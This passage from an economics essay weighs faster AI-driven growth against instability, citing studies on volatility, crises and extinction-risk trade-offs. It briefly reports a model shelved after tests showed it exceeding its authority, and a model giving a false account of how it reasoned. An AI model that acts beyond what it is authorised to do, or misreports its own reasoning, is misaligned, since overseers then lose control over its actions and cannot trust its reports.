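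Mathematics and the translation of Bun, unlike most work, have an exact test of success that people can state in advance. Nobody can write such a test for a good school or a sound foreign policy. In medicine a test often exists but is slow. If a new drug's benefits take five years to appear, a trial takes at least five years, however quickly AI designed the drug. Knowing how the drug works could save time by ruling out some trials, as it could with Zittrain's pairs of drugs.

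### AI that explains its own work

AI can also reduce the effort that understanding takes. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of surveyed developers use AI to understand proposed changes or to guide their review. If such help halved people's share of a job from 20 per cent to 10, machines 100 times as fast would make the whole job 9.2 times as fast instead of 4.8. Skipping half of the human work would give the same gain, but with AI's help nobody has to accept code they don't understand.

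The explanations have to be right, and a model's account of its own reasoning can be false, as it was when Claude described how it had added two numbers. But an explanation can be useful even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. A reviewer wants to know what a piece of code does and can check the explanation against the code. Of the surveyed developers, 89 per cent said they check whether AI comments on the changes they review are valid. This checking also takes time, so explanations reduce the human share of the work but don't eliminate it.

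Mathematics offers some early evidence that people can build on what AI finds. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its model's disproof of a Paul Erdős conjecture, shared in May 2026, had already led to further work. It published the ten newer results with Lean proofs and explanations written by the model. But OpenAI is describing its own success, and ten selected results are much easier to explain well than 722. For the October release, it provided summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 groups of results.

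### Delays from unpredictable behaviour

People may also hesitate to use a system they don't understand, which would slow growth. In September 2026 Reuters reported (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*) that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

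OpenAI held the model back despite strong competition, which suggests that skipping its checks would have hurt the company. The decision also counts against the idea that rivals leave companies no choice. But OpenAI already had an earlier version of Astra to sell, so waiting cost it less than it would have cost a company with no other product.

The delay also shows that testing is a limited substitute for understanding. A test can reveal that a model sometimes exceeds its authority without revealing why. Engineers who know the cause can repair it and predict whether the repair will hold in new situations. Without that knowledge, they must retrain the model and test it again, and they can't tell how many attempts they will need. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether knowing the cause would have let the company release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, since the problem might still have been hard to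 fix.

Human checking has also delayed the release of a proof. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had solved part of a problem about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page argument private while five physicists decide what to do with it. They want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it, so other researchers can't use it yet.

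## How much instability faster growth is worth

Waiting until people have checked a system reduces output, but using it unchecked may end in a crash. To choose, people need some idea of how much instability a given amount of extra growth is worth. Economists disagree about whether faster growth comes with more instability. Fischer Black argued in 1987 that countries may have to choose between risky technologies with high average returns and safe ones with low returns. If so, the fastest-growing countries should also be the most volatile. But volatility could instead slow growth, because firms that can't predict demand may build the wrong factories, or none.

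### Volatile countries and crisis-prone countries

Ramey and Ramey (1995), in *Cross-Country Evidence on the Link Between Volatility and Growth*, compared 92 countries between 1962 and 1985. They measured volatility by the standard deviation of yearly growth in output per person, which is roughly how far growth strays from its average in a typical year. It was 1.8 percentage points in Sweden and 17.5 in Iraq. The line that best fitted the data was

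average growth = 3.0 − 0.154 × volatility,

so a country with five points more volatility grew about 0.8 points a year more slowly. Volatility explained only about 6 per cent of the differences in growth, and Botswana grew fastest of all despite being four times as volatile as Sweden. When Ramey and Ramey took account of investment, schooling, population growth and initial income, the coefficient rose in size to −0.211. In a sample of 24 mostly rich countries from 1952 to 1988, they found no clear relationship until they made the same adjustments, which gave −0.385.

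In the rich countries, Ramey and Ramey also separated predictable swings in growth from surprises. Surprises went with much slower growth, while predictable swings went with slightly faster growth, though that result was weaker. They think surprises do harm because firms commit to plans that turn out wrong. If they are right, a system that nobody can predict could slow growth even if it never collapses. But the larger sample didn't show the same pattern, and the study didn't measure people's understanding in either sample.

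Rancière, Tornell and Westermann (2008), in *Systemic Crises and Growth*, found that countries with occasional financial crises grew faster. They measured the skewness of growth in bank lending, which is the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Rare, large falls make it negative. Suppose lending in one country grows by 11 per cent and shrinks by 1 per cent in alternate years, while in another it grows by 7 per cent a year for nine years and shrinks by 13 per cent in the tenth. Both countries have average growth of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, but skewness is 0 in the first and −2.7 in the second.

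Steinkamp and Westermann (2018), in *Systemic Crisis and Growth Revisited*, re-estimated the relationship for the same 58 countries from 1961 to 2000 and got a coefficient of −0.221 on skewness. On that estimate, output per person would grow about 0.6 points a year faster in the country with the crisis. The same regression gave a coefficient of −0.037 on the standard deviation of lending growth, so more volatile lending went with slower growth. The two findings are compatible because countries grew faster when lending rose quickly for years and occasionally crashed than when it swung up and down all the time.

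Rancière and colleagues explain this with a model of countries where lenders have trouble enforcing contracts, so firms can't borrow enough. If many firms take the same risk, for example by borrowing in foreign currency, lenders expect a government rescue if it goes wrong, so they lend more. This raises both investment and the chance of a crisis. In Gorton and Ordoñez's model, lenders also lend more than they otherwise would, but because they don't know what their collateral is worth. Rancière and colleagues' model doesn't require anyone to be ignorant. So even if crises come with faster growth in these countries, inscrutability may have nothing to do with it.

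### What later studies found

The link between crises and faster growth weakened once the data included the 2008 crisis. When Steinkamp and Westermann added the decade to 2010, the coefficient fell from −0.221 to −0.094 and was no longer statistically significant. The original study had contrasted Thailand, an open economy that grew quickly despite a severe crisis, with the more closed and cautious India, but by 2016 India had grown more than Thailand since 1980. The link still held in countries that had freed their financial markets and enforced contracts moderately well, with a coefficient of −0.265. It also appeared in 17 of today's rich countries between 1874 and 1913, when many of them were still developing. Westermann worked on both studies, so the later one isn't independent confirmation, and he and Steinkamp warn against crediting crises for growth.

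Ramey and Ramey's result also has problems. Chatterjee and Shukayev (2006), in *Are Average Growth Rate and Volatility Related?*, reproduced it but found that it depended on which countries were in the sample and how growth was measured. Ramey and Ramey used changes in the logarithm of output, which are lower on average than percentage changes when growth is volatile. If output rises by 20 per cent one year and falls by 20 per cent the next, the average percentage change is zero, but the average change in the logarithm is about −2 per cent a year. For a volatility of *σ* the shortfall is roughly *σ*²/2, or 0.1 points a year when volatility is 5 points and 0.5 when it is 10. The difference between those two figures would account for about half of the gap in growth that Ramey and Ramey's simple line implies between two such countries. The gap is still real, because people whose income rises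 by 20 per cent and then falls by 20 per cent end up 4 per cent poorer.

Results also depend on whether researchers compare countries or industries. Imbs (2002), in *Why the Link Between Volatility and Growth Is Both Positive and Negative*, found that volatile countries grew more slowly but volatile industries grew faster. When one industry has a bad year, others may have a good one, so national output changes little. Slow national growth goes with swings that hit many industries at once. Imbs (2007) adds that volatile industries attract a lot of investment, as Black's argument would suggest. An economy may therefore benefit from risky industries as long as they don't all fail together.

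Bakas, Chortareas and Magkonis (2018), in *Volatility and Growth*, collected 1,010 estimates from 84 studies. Of these, 41 per cent showed that volatility significantly reduced growth, 17 per cent showed a significant increase, and 42 per cent showed no significant effect. The average estimate was −0.05, a third of the size of Ramey and Ramey's simplest estimate, although the studies measured volatility in different ways. So there is little sign that countries in general can grow faster by accepting more instability. The best case for such a trade-off comes from a particular group of countries with a particular problem in their credit markets.

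### The price of a permanent loss

Suppose some technology does bring both faster growth and more crashes. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a crash and *L* the share of output that it destroys for good. If growth afterwards continues at the old rate from the lower level, crashes reduce average growth, measured in logarithms, by

−*p* ln(1 − *L*).

A 30 per cent loss is a fall of 0.357 in natural logarithms, so a 5 per cent chance of one each year lowers average log growth by 0.05 × 0.357, or about 1.8 percentage points a year. Raising growth from 2 to 4 per cent adds 1.9 points on the same log scale, which roughly offsets the crashes.

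But outcomes vary widely around the average. After seventy years, an economy that grew safely at 2 per cent would be four times as rich as at the start. One that grew at 4 per cent would be 5.3 times as rich if it had suffered three crashes, but only 3.7 times as rich if it had suffered four. The faster economy would have about a 47 per cent chance of suffering four or more crashes, and so of ending up poorer than the safe one.

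Crashes matter much less if the losses are temporary. If output returned to its old path three years after each crash, the crashes would keep it about 4.5 per cent below that path on average but wouldn't slow its growth. Two extra percentage points of annual growth would make up for that in little more than two years. But if people don't understand what failed, they may be unable to repair it or afraid to use it again, which could turn a temporary loss into a lasting one.

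Using logarithms also builds in a judgement about how people value money, namely that doubling a small income is worth exactly as much as doubling a large one. Economists often allow for people who care more about avoiding losses, with a number *γ* that is 1 in the logarithmic case and higher for more cautious people. The growth needed to make up for the crashes is then

ln[1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *L*)^(1−*γ*)] / (*γ* − 1).

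It comes to 2.1 points when *γ* is 2 and 2.5 points when *γ* is 3. Moderately cautious people would therefore turn down a bargain that looks fair in logarithms.

This calculation breaks down if the economy never recovers. As *L* approaches 1, the logarithm of what remains goes to minus infinity, so no amount of growth could compensate for even a tiny chance of total collapse. Averaging output itself, rather than its logarithm, gives an equally strange answer. With a 5 per cent chance each year of losing everything, growth of 5.3 per cent in the good years keeps average output constant, and anything faster seems like an improvement. But the chance of surviving seventy years is below 3 per cent, and the average combines great wealth in those few cases with nothing in the rest. Growth can compensate for a 30 per cent loss because people go on producing afterwards. To decide how much risk of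 a permanent collapse to accept, people have to put a value on civilisation continuing.

### Growth as long as civilisation lasts

In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), a book about what societies owe to the distant future, Cowen argues that they should aim for the highest growth they can sustain, as long as they respect basic human rights. He means growth in "Wealth Plus", which includes leisure and a good environment as well as the goods that national statistics count. His main reason is that growth compounds. He writes that if the United States had grown one percentage point a year more slowly between 1870 and 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans were.

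Cowen also thinks a benefit shouldn't count for less just because it comes later. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a dollar of output a century from now is worth less than one cent today. With no discounting, it is worth a full dollar, which makes growth far more valuable and collapse far worse. He therefore asks how to make civilisation more stable as well as how to raise growth.

Cowen doesn't say how much growth would justify a given loss of stability. If stability is an absolute condition, it rules out any technology that makes collapse even slightly more likely; otherwise, somebody must decide how much extra risk is too much. Cowen accepts that nobody can foresee most long-run effects of an action, and takes this as a reason to favour benefits as large and clear as those of growth. His argument requires people to recognise which systems could bring down a civilisation, even if they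 never come to understand everything they use, and this is hardest with systems nobody can explain.

### How quickly extra consumption loses its value

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, does work out an exchange rate. In his simplest model, people can use advanced AI for *T* years. It makes consumption grow at a rate *g* but carries a yearly chance *δ* of human extinction, so humanity survives with probability e^(−*δT*). People should go on using it until

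*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*,

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000 per person, so *v* is now roughly 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and another dollar matters less to them.

How fast it rises depends on *γ*, and this matters a great deal. Jones supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year with a 1 per cent chance of extinction. People should then stop when *v* reaches 10.

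| *γ* | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

When *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and a one-in-three chance of extinction can be worth accepting. When *γ* is 2 or more, well-being has an upper limit no matter how much people consume, so rich people gain little from becoming much richer. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, people shouldn't use the AI in any of these cases. Jones says the risks are "completely made up" and serve only to illustrate the trade-off.

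The same rule applies to more ordinary gains. With *v* at 6, a technology that adds two percentage points to growth is worth using only if its yearly chance of causing extinction is below 0.33 per cent. People who consume less would accept a higher risk. When *γ* is 2, *v* is only 2.5 for someone who consumes half the American average, so that person would accept more than twice the risk. Everyone would share the risk, so neither richer nor poorer people can choose only for themselves.

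Jones finds one important exception, which is if AI also helped people live longer. People would then be weighing the risk of death against longer lives, and extra years of life don't lose value as quickly as extra consumption does. He shows that large improvements in health can justify large risks, even for people who care a lot about the future.

In the model, *δ* is known and constant. People never learn how to make the AI safer, and using it for longer neither reveals nor reduces the danger, so they can limit the risk only by stopping. If researchers could halve the yearly risk by studying the system first, people with a *γ* of 1 should use it for much longer, and a brief delay could be very valuable.

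### Hurrying through a dangerous period

Stopping is safe in Jones's model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object in *Existential Risk and Growth* that stopping may not be safe in a world that already has dangerous technology. If progress had stopped in 1960, people would still have had to live with nuclear weapons year after year, without any later inventions that might have made them safer.

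Suppose the dangerous period lasts until people are four times as rich as they are now, and each year of it carries a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe. At 2 per cent growth, the period lasts 70 years and the total chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent. At 4 per cent growth, it lasts 35 years and the total chance is 16 per cent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this kind of danger state risk because it comes from remaining in a given state of technology.

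Progress can also be dangerous in itself, since somebody has to carry out the experiments. A passage from the paper that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes explains when this transition risk makes speed harmful. If doubling the pace of experiments merely doubles the yearly risk, faster growth brings the danger forward without changing the total. If it more than doubles the yearly risk, the total goes up. Let *s* be the speed of growth and suppose that the yearly transition risk rises with its square. The two risks over the whole period then add up to

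*a*/*s* + *bs*,

where *a* and *b* measure how serious state risk and transition risk are. The total is smallest when *s* = √(*a*/*b*). As long as there is any state risk, this is above zero, so complete stagnation is never safest.

Suppose, as an invented example, that at 2 per cent growth state risk is seven times as large as transition risk, and the two together give a 33 per cent chance of catastrophe. The safest growth rate is then a little over 5 per cent, which cuts the chance to about 23 per cent. At 30 per cent growth, the rate that Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive, the chance would be around half. So the argument can support faster growth than today's but still count against growth as fast as the most extreme AI forecasts. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the safest rate "may easily be high", but that depends on how dangerous rapid experiments are, which nobody has measured.

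Their other argument is that richer people will pay more for safety. Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020) quotes an essay in which Aschenbrenner describes risk as rising and then falling as a society grows richer. Faster growth brings the fall sooner. In his original model, the yearly risk is

*δ̄C*^*ε* / *H*^*β*,

where *C* is the production of consumer goods, *H* the production of safety, and *δ̄*, *ε* and *β* are constants. If *ε* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.4, each doubling of consumption requires 2.8 times as much safety just to keep the risk level. Aschenbrenner, in *Existential Risk and Growth*, concedes that catastrophe may be unavoidable if consumption adds a lot of risk and returns to research fall quickly.

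*Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* calls this equation a vast simplification with little evidence behind it. A commenter in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objects that countries may build dangerous weapons out of fear of being conquered, no matter how rich they are. Greater wealth would then fund more of these weapons as well as more safety.

Another assumption of the model is that money and better technology can improve safety, which often requires finding out why something is dangerous. Faster growth helps if this knowledge grows along with technology, but some of it may take time that money can't shorten. Suppose each new technology stays dangerous until people have studied it for twenty years. People are then exposed to each one for twenty years at any speed of growth, so faster growth no longer lowers the total risk. It also puts more unexplained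 technologies in use at once. If doubling the speed raises their number from two to four, the number of pairs that could interact rises from one to six. Even if the whole period lasts half as long, people face three times as much risk from interactions.

### Adopting slowly while learning

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models a new technology that raises growth in many sectors but might cause a disaster. The longer it goes without causing one, the more reason people have to think it is safe. The best policy is usually to start with a few sectors and speed up later. As Jones sums it up, delay makes sense only if some of the damage is hard to reverse. If every sector could go straight back to the old technology, there would be much less reason to wait.

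A calculation shows how such learning works. Suppose a technology has a 50 per cent chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous one has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year. After five years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls to 25 per cent, and after ten years to 10 per cent.

If the technology would raise growth from 2 to 4 per cent, delaying it for five years leaves output about 9 per cent lower at every later date. Measured by the logarithm of output, that is as bad as a 27 per cent chance of permanently losing 30 per cent of output. The delay is worthwhile only if what people learn reduces the chance of such a loss by at least 27 percentage points. Trying the technology in a few sectors first sacrifices less output, because those sectors benefit immediately and the rest of the economy waits only until the trial ends.

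Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if the damage grows with a technology's productivity, faster improvement in the technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner advise the opposite, largely because they have a different danger in mind. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the old technology is safe to keep using, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that people are already in danger.

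In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people eventually learn whether a technology causes disasters, but not necessarily why. If the danger appears only when nearly everyone uses the technology, as when thousands of traders rely on the same model, ten years without a disaster in a few sectors is weak evidence that it would be safe in all of them. Someone who could explain the technology might foresee the problem from a small trial, and might also clear a safe technology for general use years earlier. Firms may not wait for a track record or an explanation, since they don't pay for all the damage a disaster does to others. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider rules that keep a new technology out of the sectors where it could do the most harm until people know more about it.
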